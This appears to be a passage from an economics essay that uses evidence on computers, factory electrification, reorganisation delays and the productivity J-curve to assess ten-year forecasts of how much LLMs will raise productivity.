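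Online selling was one of the most visible changes of the period, but it contributed very little to growth. Online sales were worth at most $135 billion in 1999. If selling online saved 10% of the cost, the saving was at most $15 billion, or 0.2% of business output. Spread over four years, that is less than 0.1 percentage points of growth a year.

### Did the users of IT gain?

If computers helped the firms that bought them, productivity should have accelerated most in the industries that used them heavily. Stiroh tested this in *Investing in Information Technology* (2001) with data on 61 industries. He called an industry IT-intensive if IT's share of its capital in 1995 was above the median of 3.8%. Measuring IT before the acceleration reduced the risk that any link he found came from successful industries spending their profits on computers.

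| Industries, weighted by employment | Productivity growth 1987–95, % a year | 1995–99 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of IT (2) | 8.24 | 11.90 | +3.66 |
| Heavy users of IT (26) | 1.24 | 2.61 | +1.37 |
| Others (29) | 0.98 | 1.11 | +0.13 |

Among the industries with the necessary data (four lacked it), those that used IT heavily gained far more than the rest. This is hard to explain by the boom alone, unless the boom happened to favour those industries. Stiroh warns that IT spending may stand in for other changes that came with it, such as new skills and new ways of organising work. He measures output per worker, which extra computers can raise without raising TFP, so his result is consistent with Jorgenson and Stiroh's finding of little TFP growth among users.

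The best-known sceptic, the economist Robert Gordon, argued in 1999 that output per hour normally rises in a boom because firms use their staff and machines more fully. After removing this effect, he found that the underlying growth rate had risen by only 0.3 points, all of it explained by computer manufacturing. This implied that businesses' use of computers had added nothing to the acceleration. Oliner and Sichel report that revised official data raised his estimate of the underlying increase to about 0.5 points, of which computer manufacturing still explained 0.3. His original conclusion no longer held, but much of his case depends on how much of the acceleration was cyclical, which is hard to judge before a boom ends.

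In 2001 the consulting firm McKinsey also found that the gains were concentrated, with six sectors accounting for almost all of the net acceleration: retail, wholesale, securities trading, telecoms, semiconductors and computer manufacturing. This is compatible with Stiroh's finding that productivity growth rose in 38 of 61 industries, because gains and losses in the other sectors largely cancelled out. McKinsey attributed much of the improvement in retail to competition from Walmart, whose large stores and efficient distribution forced rivals to copy it or lose customers. Computers helped to run that system, but hotels and retail banks also spent heavily on IT without a similar improvement.

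The strongest evidence against a broad computer revolution comes from manufacturing. Acemoglu and colleagues followed 387 manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009. Industries whose IT investment was one standard deviation above average pulled ahead in output per worker by roughly 10% a decade. But nearly all of this gain came from the 28 industries that made computers and related equipment. Among the rest, heavy IT investors gained a few percentage points in the late 1990s but had lost them by 2009.

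Acemoglu and colleagues checked whether computer spending was a poor measure of modern factory technology. They replaced it with survey data on 17 technologies, including robots and computer-controlled machine tools, and found larger gains in output per worker in the 1980s and 1990s but almost none after 1999. Where output per worker did rise, output was falling relative to other industries and employment was falling faster, although a technology that cuts costs should normally help an industry sell more.

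This result doesn't rule out a national gain from using IT. It excludes retail and wholesale, where McKinsey found large gains, and because it compares industries, it would miss a benefit that reached every factory equally. The most defensible reading is that producing IT certainly raised growth, using it helped in some large service industries, and many other users gained little. For a forecast based on office tasks, the gains from using IT matter most, and they are also the most disputed.

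### The fade after 2004

Every part of the boom connected with IT weakened after 2004. Byrne and colleagues estimate that the contribution of IT investment to annual productivity growth fell by 0.42 percentage points, and the contribution from producing IT fell by 0.44 points. TFP growth in the rest of business fell by more, 0.84 points, to almost zero. IT still accounted for more than a third of productivity growth, but its contribution was slightly smaller than before 1995.

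The 2008 financial crisis may have worsened the slowdown but cannot have started it, because the slowdown began several years earlier. Gordon's explanation is that the most valuable uses of computers and the internet boosted growth for about a decade, and that later devices changed less about how people work. The pattern in the table is consistent with this, since some gains, such as those from replacing a firm's paper stock records, can be made only once.

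Byrne and colleagues were more hopeful in 2013. Official price data suggested that progress in chips had slowed, but the researchers found evidence of continued rapid price declines not captured in the official data. They projected labour productivity growth of about 1.8% a year, or 2.5% if faster progress in IT spurred innovation elsewhere. Growth then averaged about 1.3% a year in 2013–2019 and 2.2% after that. The 1.8% projection looked too high through 2019, but it is close to the average for the whole period since 2013.

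Syverson (2013) points out in *Will history repeat itself?*, a comment on their work, that productivity growth also slowed at a similar stage of electrification and later accelerated again. A single precedent is weak evidence for a forecast, but it is a reason not to treat the slowdown as proof that a technology is exhausted.

### Whether the statistics missed the gains

Smartphones, online maps and free video calls spread during the years of slow growth, so many people suspected that productivity was still rising quickly and that the statistics had stopped recording it. Official figures have always missed some of the benefits of new technology, so this would explain the slowdown only if they missed much more after 2004 than before.

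In 2016, David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf tested whether measurement error explained the slowdown in US labour productivity growth after 2004. They corrected the prices of IT equipment before and after the slowdown began. This raised growth in both periods, but more in 1995–2004, when the United States made more of its own computers and chips, so the slowdown became slightly larger. They also noted that free search engines and social media mostly improve people's leisure, which GDP is not meant to measure.

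Chips' small share of output limits this explanation, just as small shares limited the effect of computers in the 1980s. If official figures understated efficiency growth in chip-making by 20 percentage points a year, and chips were still worth 0.9% of business output, measured national productivity growth would be too low by about 0.2 points, compared with a slowdown of 1.5 points.

Syverson estimated in a 2017 article that the US economy would have produced roughly $3 trillion more a year by the mid-2010s if productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace. Published estimates of the value that people got from the internet and related technologies came to far less than that. Productivity also slowed in dozens of other countries, and it did not slow more in those that used or produced more IT. Measurement error could still explain some of the missing growth, but the evidence suggests that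 it does not explain most of it.

### A forecast tested on four decades

Suppose a forecaster makes a ten-year forecast in each of 1975, 1985, 1995 and 2005, always with the same trial results showing that computers save a great deal of time on office tasks. Each time, the forecaster concludes that computers will raise productivity by 20% over ten years, as Merali does for LLMs, and so adds 1.8 percentage points a year to the recent growth rate.

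The table compares these forecasts with actual growth in output per hour. The actual figures combine averages from Byrne and colleagues with BLS averages for 1947–1973 and 2005–2019, weighted by the number of years that fall in each decade. These figures are approximate, and the first two decades both use the 1974–1995 average. Older estimates by Oliner and Sichel give 1.4% a year for 1974–90 and 1.6% for 1991–95, so the two decades probably differed little.

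| Ten years from | Recent growth, % a year | Forecast with computers | Actual growth | Error, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 | +3.0 |
| 1985 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 1.6 | +1.8 |
| 1995 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 | +0.5 |
| 2005 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 1.5 | +3.2 |

The forecast is too high every time, by an average of 2.1 points a year, and comes close only in 1995. Someone who ignored the trials and expected recent growth to continue would have missed by an average of 1.0 point a year. That person would have been right in 1985 and too low in 1995. In 1985, the trial-based forecast would have been for output per hour to rise by 40% over ten years, but it rose by about 17%.

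Part of the error comes from adding the whole effect of computers to a growth rate that already includes some of it. In 1985, for example, using and making IT already contributed about 0.8 points a year. If the forecaster first removes IT's existing contribution from recent growth, the average error falls to about 1.5 points, which is still larger than the error from ignoring the trials.

This test is also harsh because national growth depends on much besides computers. A trial of word processors, for example, could not be expected to predict the slump of the 1970s. A fairer comparison uses only the growth that came from using IT. The lower estimates below count the growth from people having more IT to work with. The higher ones also attribute to IT all TFP growth outside the industries that made it, which is very generous.

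| Ten years from | Growth from using IT, points a year | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 0.4–0.5 | 1.8 |
| 1985 | 0.4–0.5 | 1.8 |
| 1995 | 0.7–1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2005 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Even on the generous estimate, the use of IT never added as much as 1.8 points a year over a decade. The production of IT added another 0.3 to 0.7 points, but a trial of office tasks does not measure that contribution. The figure for 2005 uses data up to 2012.

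Leontief and Duchin's forecast was more accurate on this test than their reputation suggests. It implied a gain of about 0.6 points a year from 1980 to 2000, and the same method gives 0.5 to 0.8 points for those years. Luck probably helped, because they overestimated the time that word processors saved and left out some of the ways computers later proved useful.

A forecaster in 1995 could not have predicted from time savings on office tasks that the next decade would differ from the previous two. Spending and prices were better clues. Brynjolfsson wrote in 1993 that the stock of IT was growing so fast that, if computers were productive, their effect on national output should soon become visible. In 2000, Jorgenson and Stiroh warned that further growth depended on continued rapid progress in the industries that made IT. Growth from those industries fell by more than half after 2004.

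## How long reorganisation delayed the gains

Part of the long wait for gains from computers came from their small share of the capital stock. Another part may have come from the time firms needed to change how they worked. This second delay is real, because a firm that has yet to reorganise produces less than it eventually will, and perfect statistics would still show it. (The statistics can exaggerate the delay by missing what firms spend on the changes, an effect known as the productivity J-curve.)

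In 1990, the economic historian Paul David made the best-known case for such a delay, comparing computers to the electric motors that replaced steam engines in factories. He restated it in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000).

### An electric motor in place of the steam engine

In a typical American factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the drawbacks. The shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room or even the whole factory. The machines also had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever the order of the work.

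The first factories to buy large electric motors put them where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. A single motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Connecticut. During the 1890s, some factories used several motors, each turning a short shaft for one group of machines. Engineers called this group drive. A factory could stop one group while the others kept running, and it typically burned 20% to 25% less coal.

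Fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so cutting it by a quarter reduced total costs by less than 1%.

### A motor on each machine

Larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Owners no longer needed shafts, so they could arrange machines in the order of the work, move materials straight from one step to the next, and run overhead cranes where the belts had been. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building. New factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings because they no longer had to support heavy shafts.

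In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving had often raised output by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The average gain was probably smaller, because Crocker was addressing a meeting of enthusiasts and firms with disappointing results had less reason to report them.

An owner who looked only at the cost of power would have seen little reason to switch to unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Each motor had to be powerful enough for its machine's heaviest load, so the motors together often had five to seven times the capacity of a single motor driving the same group. The benefit depended on redesigning the factory, which most owners had already built.

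### Thirty-six years from the first motor to fast growth

According to Devine, electric motors first drove factory machinery in about 1883. The table combines his figures with David's for 1889.

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power capacity driving machinery in US factories |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1909 | About 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

Unit drive became the most common arrangement only in the 1920s, the same decade in which productivity growth rose sharply. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that TFP in US manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about thirty years, then grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth increased in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

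David and Wright blame much of the delay on old factories that still worked well enough. Scrapping a serviceable steam-powered plant was unprofitable, so unit drive spread mainly as firms built new plants. Suppliers also had to adapt their machines, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had done so for only 30% of their models to take their own motor. In 1909, most factory motors still ran on electricity generated on site, and cheap power from utilities became widespread only over the following decade. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, also quotes David's point that somebody had to work out the details for many kinds of factory, and that this work gradually produced architects and engineers who knew how to design them.

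The surge also had causes other than electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 real industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which encouraged employers to use labour more carefully. Ford's assembly-line methods were spreading too. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites estimates that electrification accounted for between a quarter and a half of manufacturing TFP growth in 1919–29. Manufacturing TFP grew 5% a year, so electrification added roughly 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points a year to growth in that sector alone.

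### A test on cotton mills

National figures cannot show whether the factories that electrified were the ones that gained. Damron tested this with records of 714 cotton mills in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, when the share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. TFP was about 12% higher in mills with electricity than in those without.

Well-run mills might have been both more productive and quicker to electrify. Damron therefore compared the change in each mill's productivity when it adopted electricity with the change at mills that did not adopt it at the time. The gain was still 9%, so lasting differences between mills explain only a small part of the gap. The method cannot rule out the effects of other changes made at the same time, such as a new owner replacing the manager as well as buying motors.

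Extra machinery and power explained little of the gain, and the mills did not start making more valuable cloth or running more night shifts. Damron concludes that the mills must have rearranged their machines, although the records do not describe floor plans. Mills that relied entirely on electricity were considerably more productive than those that kept some steam or water power. This fits David's account, but the comparison does not control for lasting differences between mills.

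### Computers in old organisations

David saw a similar pattern in offices. Firms added personal computers to their existing mainframes and often used the new machines as little more than terminals, much as factories had connected electric motors to their old shafts.

The same thing could happen on a modern factory floor. In *Beyond Computation*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt describe a large medical products manufacturer, which they call MacroMed, that bought computer-controlled machines to make a greater variety of goods. On the old equipment, its workers had rightly learned to avoid stopping a machine to change products. They kept following that rule, so the flexible machines turned out large batches just as the old ones had. Management eventually moved the equipment to a new site with young workers who did not know the old routines. Productivity rose so much that managers had the windows painted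 black to keep competitors from looking in.

One company's experience is weak evidence of how long firms usually take. In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied 527 large US firms from 1987 to 1994. They compared the growth of each firm's computers with the growth in its output that extra labour and other capital did not explain. Computers contributed about what a normal return on their cost would imply when measured over one year, but up to five times as much when measured over five to seven years.

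Brynjolfsson and Hitt's 2000 draft of *Computing Productivity* attributes the increase to organisational changes that firms made over several years. On this reading, firms had also paid for staff training and new procedures to get the larger return, but the calculation attributes that return to the computers alone.

Part of the measured effect of computers may arise because better firms buy more of them. Comparing growth instead of levels removes any advantage that a firm has throughout the period, because a firm that is always efficient and well equipped shows no unusual growth in productivity or computers. In an earlier study that compared levels, Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that allowing for lasting differences between firms cut the estimated effect of IT by about half.

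Firms might also spend the proceeds of a good year on computers. Brynjolfsson and Hitt checked for this with instrumental variables, which influence computer purchases but should not affect output in any other way. The estimated effect of computers usually rose, which suggests that spare cash does not explain the effect. They admit that good instruments are scarce and that causation probably runs in both directions.

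Data errors could account for some of the increase over time. An error in the recorded number of computers can be larger than the true change over one year, but it matters less over seven years, when the true change is bigger. The finding that returns grow is therefore more reliable than the estimate that they grow by a factor of five.

### Work organisation and management

If reorganisation explains the larger returns, computers should be worth more to firms that have reorganised. Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt tested this in a 2002 study based on a survey of about 400 large firms. They asked who made decisions, how skilled the workforce was and how much the firm invested in training. Firms with more IT gave more authority to individual workers and teams, and had better-educated workers.

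Brynjolfsson and Hitt's review gives figures from a 2000 version of the study. A 1% increase in IT was associated with a percentage rise in output that was 13% larger in firms more decentralised than the median. Firms in the top half for both IT and decentralisation were on average 5% more productive than firms in the top half for only one.

Managers who like new ideas might buy computers and set up teams because both are fashionable. The survey addresses this by also considering productivity, since following two fashions at once would not by itself make a firm more productive. This does less to rule out the possibility that excellent managers choose both and would have done well anyway.

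Takeovers offer a better test because they change a workplace's management while leaving much of the rest the same. In *Americans Do IT Better*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) studied US-owned companies operating in Europe, where productivity had not accelerated after 1995 as it had in the United States. These companies got more output from their IT than other multinationals did, especially in the industries behind the American acceleration. The US-owned companies faced the same local markets and regulations as their competitors, so US conditions cannot easily explain the difference.

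The economists then used British data to follow workplaces that changed hands. Those bought by US multinationals became more productive in their use of IT. The working-paper version of *Americans Do I.T. Better* reports no such improvement in workplaces that looked the same beforehand but were bought by multinationals from other countries. This answers much of the objection about better firms, although American buyers may still have been better at spotting workplaces with hidden potential.

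Bloom and colleagues also combined data on firms in seven European countries with a survey of management. They traced most of the American advantage to tougher "people management", which covers how firms hire, promote, reward and dismiss staff. The result shows that management affects the return on IT, but it doesn't show how long a typical firm would take to adopt better practices if it were not taken over.

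### The Penn Wharton projection

Merali's formula contains no delay between AI becoming able to do a task and firms using it for that task. Arnon includes one in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, published in September 2025 by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The paper starts with Acemoglu's framework and multiplies the eventual gain by the share of adoption completed each year.

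Arnon estimates that 40% of US labour income comes from exposed tasks, about twice Acemoglu's share, mainly because Arnon includes tasks that AI could do 50% to 90% of, while Acemoglu counts only those it could do almost entirely. If using AI is feasible for 23% of the exposed tasks, which is Acemoglu's figure, firms use it on tasks worth just under 10% of GDP. Arnon estimates that AI saves 25% of labour costs on these tasks, and expects the saving to reach 40% over the coming decades as the tools improve.

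The adoption path combines four earlier technologies: personal computers from 1981, the internet from 1995, cloud computing from 2006 and smartphones from 2007. After ten years, 40% to 50% of workers were using each technology, and adoption then slowed sharply.

On these assumptions, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and about 0.2 at the peak in 2032. The contribution halves by the end of the 2030s and eventually settles just below 0.04 points, because the industries that use AI most also grow faster. TFP is 1.5% higher by 2035 than it would have been without AI, nearly 3% higher by 2055 and 3.7% higher by 2075.

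Arnon expects about two-fifths of the gain by 2075 to arrive by 2035. The rest comes later partly because adoption is slow, but also because Arnon expects the tools to improve and a larger share of the economy to become exposed to them. The low feasibility share also reduces the total gain, as it does in Acemoglu's forecast.

The adoption path may also be too fast, because it records when people began to use a technology at work, not when their employers had reorganised around it. The firms in Brynjolfsson and Hitt's sample already owned computers, and their returns still rose over the following five to seven years.

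### How to put a delay into a ten-year forecast

New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped path, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A forecaster can describe such a path with two numbers: the year m in which half of the eventual gain has arrived, and the number of years w that it takes to rise from 10% to 90%. A common formula for the share that has arrived by year t is

share(t) = 1 / (1 + 81^((m − t)/w))

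and the gain during a ten-year forecast is

eventual gain × (share(10) − share(0)).

Subtracting share(0) excludes any gains that had already arrived when the forecast began. The table applies the formula to an eventual gain of 12.2%, which follows from Merali's inputs with an elasticity of substitution of 1.

| Path | Halfway point | Years from 10% to 90% | Share arrived at start | Share arrived by year 10 | Gain in first decade | Gain in second decade |
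|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Year 5 | 10 | 10% | 90% | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| Fast, but five years later | Year 10 | 10 | 1% | 50% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Slow | Year 15 | 20 | 4% | 25% | 2.6% | 6.1% |

On the fast path, 80% of the eventual gain arrives in the first decade, compared with only about 21% on the slow path. This lowers the ten-year forecast from 9.8% to 2.6%, although the eventual gain is the same. The middle row assumes that firms adopt AI on the fast path but that the gains arrive five years later, while they reorganise. This assumption is a little pessimistic, because Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that computers earned a normal return even in the first year.

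On the slow path, AI adds less than 0.3 percentage points a year during the first decade and about 0.6 during the second. Someone who judged AI after ten years would probably conclude that it had disappointed, even though its largest gains would come in the following decade.

Earlier technologies give a rough idea of where to put the halfway point. The middle of the 1995–2004 boom came about 19 years after the launch of the IBM PC. If LLMs took as long after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the halfway point would fall in late 2041, or year 16 of a forecast that starts in December 2025, which is close to the slow path. For the electric motor, about 41 years passed between its first use in a factory and the middle of the 1920s surge. On that timetable, very little of the gain would arrive by 2035.

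David warned against using history in this way. He noticed that small electric motors and computers had spread at almost the same rate, each gaining about 26% a year relative to other equipment over comparable periods. But he thought such matches were usually coincidences. How fast a technology spreads depends on decisions firms and governments have not yet made, and AI may need less new equipment than electricity did.

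Reorganisation can also make the eventual gain much larger than early results suggest. A forecaster in 1900 who scaled up the saving in coal would have predicted a cost reduction of less than 1%, but the mills Damron studied raised their TFP by about 9%. Trials of LLMs mostly measure people doing their existing tasks, so 12.2% could be too low for firms that redesign their work around AI. But even if the eventual gain were twice as large, the gain in the first ten years would be only about 5.2% on the slow path.

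## How unmeasured investment bends the statistics

When a factory buys a robot, statisticians count the robot as investment, which is part of GDP. When it spends the same amount on retraining staff and working out where to put the robot, statisticians usually record only a cost. Measured productivity therefore dips while firms are reorganising, and later rises faster than true productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson call this the productivity J-curve, because the line dips before it climbs, like a J.

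### A firm that redesigns its work

Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year. Ten of them then spend three years redesigning how the firm works, while the other 90 make 90 units a year. If the redesign is worth as much as the goods the ten would have made, the firm's true output is still 100 a year, but statisticians count only 90. Afterwards the ten return to production, and all 100 workers together make 115 units a year.

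| Period | Measured output per worker | True output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Before the redesign | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| During the redesign | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| After the redesign | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 28% (1.15/0.90 = 1.28). The true gain is 15%.

The true gain in TFP is smaller still. The firm gave up 30 units of output to carry out the redesign, which is a kind of capital, like a machine. If the firm has to earn 20% a year on it to cover interest and wear, 6 of the 15 extra units go toward covering that, and TFP has risen by only about 9%. Statisticians who don't know the asset exists attribute the whole 15% to TFP.

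### The formula for the error

Syverson and his co-authors derive the error from ordinary growth accounting. With their terms grouped slightly differently, the result is

error = η × (gA − gI) + s × gU

The error is measured TFP growth minus true TFP growth, so a negative number means that the official figure is too low. The other terms are:

- η (eta), hidden investment as a share of true output
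- gA, measured TFP growth
- gI, the growth rate of hidden investment
- s, the share of true output that pays for the hidden assets firms already own
- gU, the growth rate of the stock of those assets

The η term comes from leaving new hidden assets out of output. It is negative when hidden investment grows faster than measured TFP, as it usually does when a technology is new. The s term comes from leaving existing hidden assets out of inputs, and it is positive while the stock is growing. At first firms own few such assets, so s is close to zero and the official figure is too low. As the stock builds up, s rises and the official figure eventually becomes too high.

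Nobody can observe the hidden stock directly, so the three economists simplify the formula before using it. They assume that hidden assets grow as fast as visible capital, at a rate gK. They also allow for the common practice of crediting visible capital with all income that does not go to labour. The error is then

error = η × [gA − (gI − gK)]

The error changes sign when hidden investment grows faster than the capital stock by exactly the rate of measured TFP growth (gI − gK = gA). One sentence in the 2020 working paper states that fast capital growth pushes the error the other way, but this does not follow from the formula. The table shows an economy where hidden investment is 5% of true output, capital grows by 3% a year and measured TFP grows by 1%.

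| Growth of hidden investment, % a year | True TFP growth, % a year | Error, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.8 | +0.2 |

Official figures can start to overstate growth while firms are still increasing their unmeasured investment, if the increases are slowing. Unmeasured investment that is large but steady causes little error in the growth figures.

### Estimating hidden assets from market values

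If a company owns $100 million of equipment and investors value it at $150 million, they presumably think it has another $50 million of assets missing from its accounts. With data on many companies, economists can estimate how much market value goes with each extra dollar of a particular asset. They treat anything above $1 as the value of hidden assets that came with it, such as trained staff or better procedures.

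Syverson and his co-authors tried this on research and development (R&D), using nearly 270,000 yearly records of listed US companies from 1962 to 2017. A dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about a dollar of market value, as it should be if the method works. A dollar of accumulated R&D was associated with between $1.50 and $2.80, depending on which other factors they controlled for. Correcting for these hidden assets lowered the estimated level of TFP in 2017 by only 1.6%, because companies had invested in R&D at a steady rate for decades, so the missing output and the missing inputs nearly cancelled out.

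The J-curve estimates borrow a figure for computers and software, for which there was no comparable company data. *Intangible assets* (Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang, 2002) used data from 1987 to 1997 and found that a dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value, with a standard error of $4. An earlier study of more than 1,000 US firms, Brynjolfsson and Yang's *The Intangible Benefits and Costs of Investments*, had found up to $10. The J-curve estimates use $10, which implies $9 of hidden assets for every visible dollar.

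| Asset | Market value per dollar of the asset | Corrected TFP compared with the official level |
|---|---|---|
| R&D | About $2, estimated year by year | 1.6% lower at the end of 2017 |
| Computer hardware | $10, assumed | 3.2% higher at the end of 2016 |
| Software | $10, assumed | 12.4% higher at the start of 2017 |
| Hardware and software | $10, assumed | 11.3% higher at the end of 2004, 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 |

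Software matters most because firms' spending on it grew much faster than their other investment.

### Where the computer era falls on the curve

The estimates do not support the popular account in which the slow growth of the 1970s and 1980s was the dip and the boom of 1995–2004 was the rebound.

| TFP growth, % a year | 1995–2004 | 2005–2017 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 1.63 | 0.40 | 1.23 |
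| Corrected for hidden investment | 2.20 | 0.71 | 1.49 |

According to these estimates, the official figures for the boom years were too low by nearly 0.6 points a year, because firms were investing heavily in software and the reorganisation that went with it. This suggests that the boom was not the rebound, which would have made the figures too high. The correction also makes the slowdown after 2004 larger, so unmeasured investment does not explain it.

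Unmeasured investment also explains little of the weak growth that Solow noticed. The figures above imply that corrected TFP was only about 5% higher than official TFP at the end of 1994. Even if that whole gap had opened after 1973, correcting for it would add little more than 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth, which had fallen by 1.7 points.

The estimated curves also don't follow a neat J shape. In the late 1990s the official figures understated growth by as much as 1.25 points a year because of software alone. This error had almost vanished by 2010, then rose again to 0.3 points by the end of 2016. For hardware, the official figures have overstated growth for parts of the period since 2000, as firms invested less. In a 2022 talk, Syverson judged that the first half of the hardware curve was over and that the first half of the software curve might be. A forecaster can't assume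 that a dip will last three or four years, or that there will be only one.

### Whether market value measures useful assets

All these results depend on share prices being a fair guide to what companies can produce. The model assumes perfect competition, but some companies are valuable because they can charge high prices to customers who cannot easily leave. Investors pay for those profits just as they pay for profits from a well-organised warehouse, although high prices add nothing to national output. If half of the $9 reflected market power, hidden investment would be halved and the correction to TFP nearly halved.

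Investors can also be too optimistic. The borrowed estimate ends in 1997, before the peak of the dot-com bubble, so it avoids the worst of this problem. But the market value of a dollar of R&D varied a good deal from year to year, and the usefulness of past research probably did not change as much. Cummins's *A New Approach to the Valuation of Intangible Capital* discusses the fall in Yahoo!'s market value as a problem for the method, though not necessarily a fatal one. If the earlier share price had reflected know-how inside the company, it is hard to explain how that know-how disappeared when the price fell.

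As in the studies of computers and firms' output, better-run companies may have bought more computers, so part of the $12 could reflect good management. Allowing for lasting differences between companies reduced the market value of a dollar of R&D from $2.73 to $2.16. That change is modest, but the change for software might not be.

The correction depends heavily on the $10. Because the error is proportional to η, a value of $5 would cut the software correction from 12.4% to about 6%, and a value of $2 would cut it to about 1.5%. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a much lower estimate of what firms spent, by Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs, of at least $1.70 of intangible investment, including software, for each dollar of computer and communications hardware. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since Peng estimates spending and the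 $10 is a market value. Still, the 15.9% is better treated as a high estimate than a central one.

The calculation also assumes $10 of hidden investment per dollar of software in every year. If the true figure was higher after 2004 than before, the correction could explain part of the slowdown after all. The three economists acknowledge this possibility but have no estimate of how the figure changed.

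### AI in American factories

A more direct test is to follow businesses that adopt a new technology and see whether their productivity dips and recovers. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with the US Census Bureau in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. They used a compulsory 2021 survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants and data on about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 and 2017, and tracked the firms' growth to 2021. They studied older kinds of AI than LLMs, such as cameras that spot defects and software that predicts when a machine will fail. About 23% of plants used any of these older kinds in 2021.

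The researchers combined the survey answers into an index of AI use. The table shows what went with a one-standard-deviation increase in that index.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Different plants in 2021, allowing for size, skills, management and other technology | TFP 1.3% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | Value added 1.9% lower with the same labour and capital |
| Plants in 2021, with an instrumental variable | TFP 44% lower |
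| Firms that survived from 2017 to 2021 | Employment growth 0.8 points higher, sales growth 0.5 points higher, growth in sales per worker 0.3 points higher |

The 44% needs some explanation. The instrumental variable was whether a plant's manager had not named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle to using AI. Plants with such managers used slightly more AI, by 0.08 of a standard deviation, and produced about 6% less per worker. The method attributes the whole productivity gap to that small difference in AI use, and so multiplies it by about twelve. (The 44% comes from the same calculation after also allowing for equipment.)

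If even a small part of the gap had another cause, the estimate would be far too large. For example, a manager who had never thought seriously about AI would have had no reason to complain about missing expertise. McElheran and colleagues checked for this in workshops that make small custom orders and in firms with a single plant. In those groups the managers' answers predicted neither AI use nor productivity, which is reassuring. The researchers also stress that the 44% applies only to plants whose decision to use AI depended on having the expertise, about 3% of the sample. A loss of 1% or 2% is a better guide to the typical adopter.

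The later gains are small compared with even that loss. Value added fell by 1.9%, and growth in sales per worker was then 0.3 points higher over four years. These are different measures, so one cannot be subtracted from the other, but most firms had probably not recovered the loss by 2021. The youngest firms did much better, gaining about 2%. The growth figures also leave out firms that closed before 2021, so the true average is lower if some of them closed because an AI project went wrong. McElheran and colleagues warn that their later results are probably too favourable for reasons like this.

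The study attributes the early losses to real disruption and "not just mismeasurement". Plants that used more AI had more half-finished goods on the factory floor, bought more robots and cut staff. Older plants also gave up management routines that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with production workers, which accounts for roughly half of their loss in TFP. The study therefore supports the idea of a dip followed by growth, but much of the dip would remain even with perfect statistics.

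### A dip without a payoff

Suppose the redesign at the firm with 100 workers fails. Measured output is 90 units for three years and then returns to 100. During those three years, the firm's figures are identical to those of a firm whose redesign succeeds. True output is also 90, because the ten people working on the redesign produce nothing of value, but nobody can know that at the time.

The main objection to using the J-curve in a forecast is that anyone who predicted a boom can explain disappointing figures as the dip that comes before it. If a useless technology would produce equally disappointing figures, the figures are no reason to expect a boom. Share prices do not settle whether a boom is coming, because investors are also guessing whether the spending will pay off.

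Other evidence could separate the two cases.

| What to check | If a payoff is coming | If the money is wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour at early adopters, including those that later closed | Rises above its old level and pulls ahead of similar firms | Returns to its old level at best |
| Firms with the same AI tools but different spending on training and redesign | Those that spent more gain more a few years later | Extra spending makes no difference |
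| The redesigned processes | Firms keep them and extend them to other departments | Firms drop them and write off the cost |
| The date by which gains should appear | Gains arrive roughly on time | Forecasters keep moving the date |

Peng's research on computers offers some evidence of this kind. Lichtenberg reports that the industries that gained most had invested most in redesigning work, and were not the earliest adopters or the biggest buyers of hardware. Peng also found a modest drag on productivity for four years, no statistically significant gain until after year eight, and a peak effect of about 0.6 percentage points in year 12.

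If AI followed the same timetable from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, gains would appear in about 2030 and peak in about 2034. David's warning about such comparisons applies here too, but the timetable gives a date at which the optimists could be proved wrong. Ma (2026), however, reports a claim that the United States has already reached the rising part of the curve.

### What the curve does to a ten-year forecast

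At the firm with 100 workers, the measured growth rate over ten years depends on when the ten years begin and end.

| Ten-year window | Measured change | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Starts before the redesign, ends during it | −10% | −1.0% |
| Starts before the redesign, ends after it | +15% | +1.4% |
| Starts during the redesign, ends after it | +28% | +2.5% |

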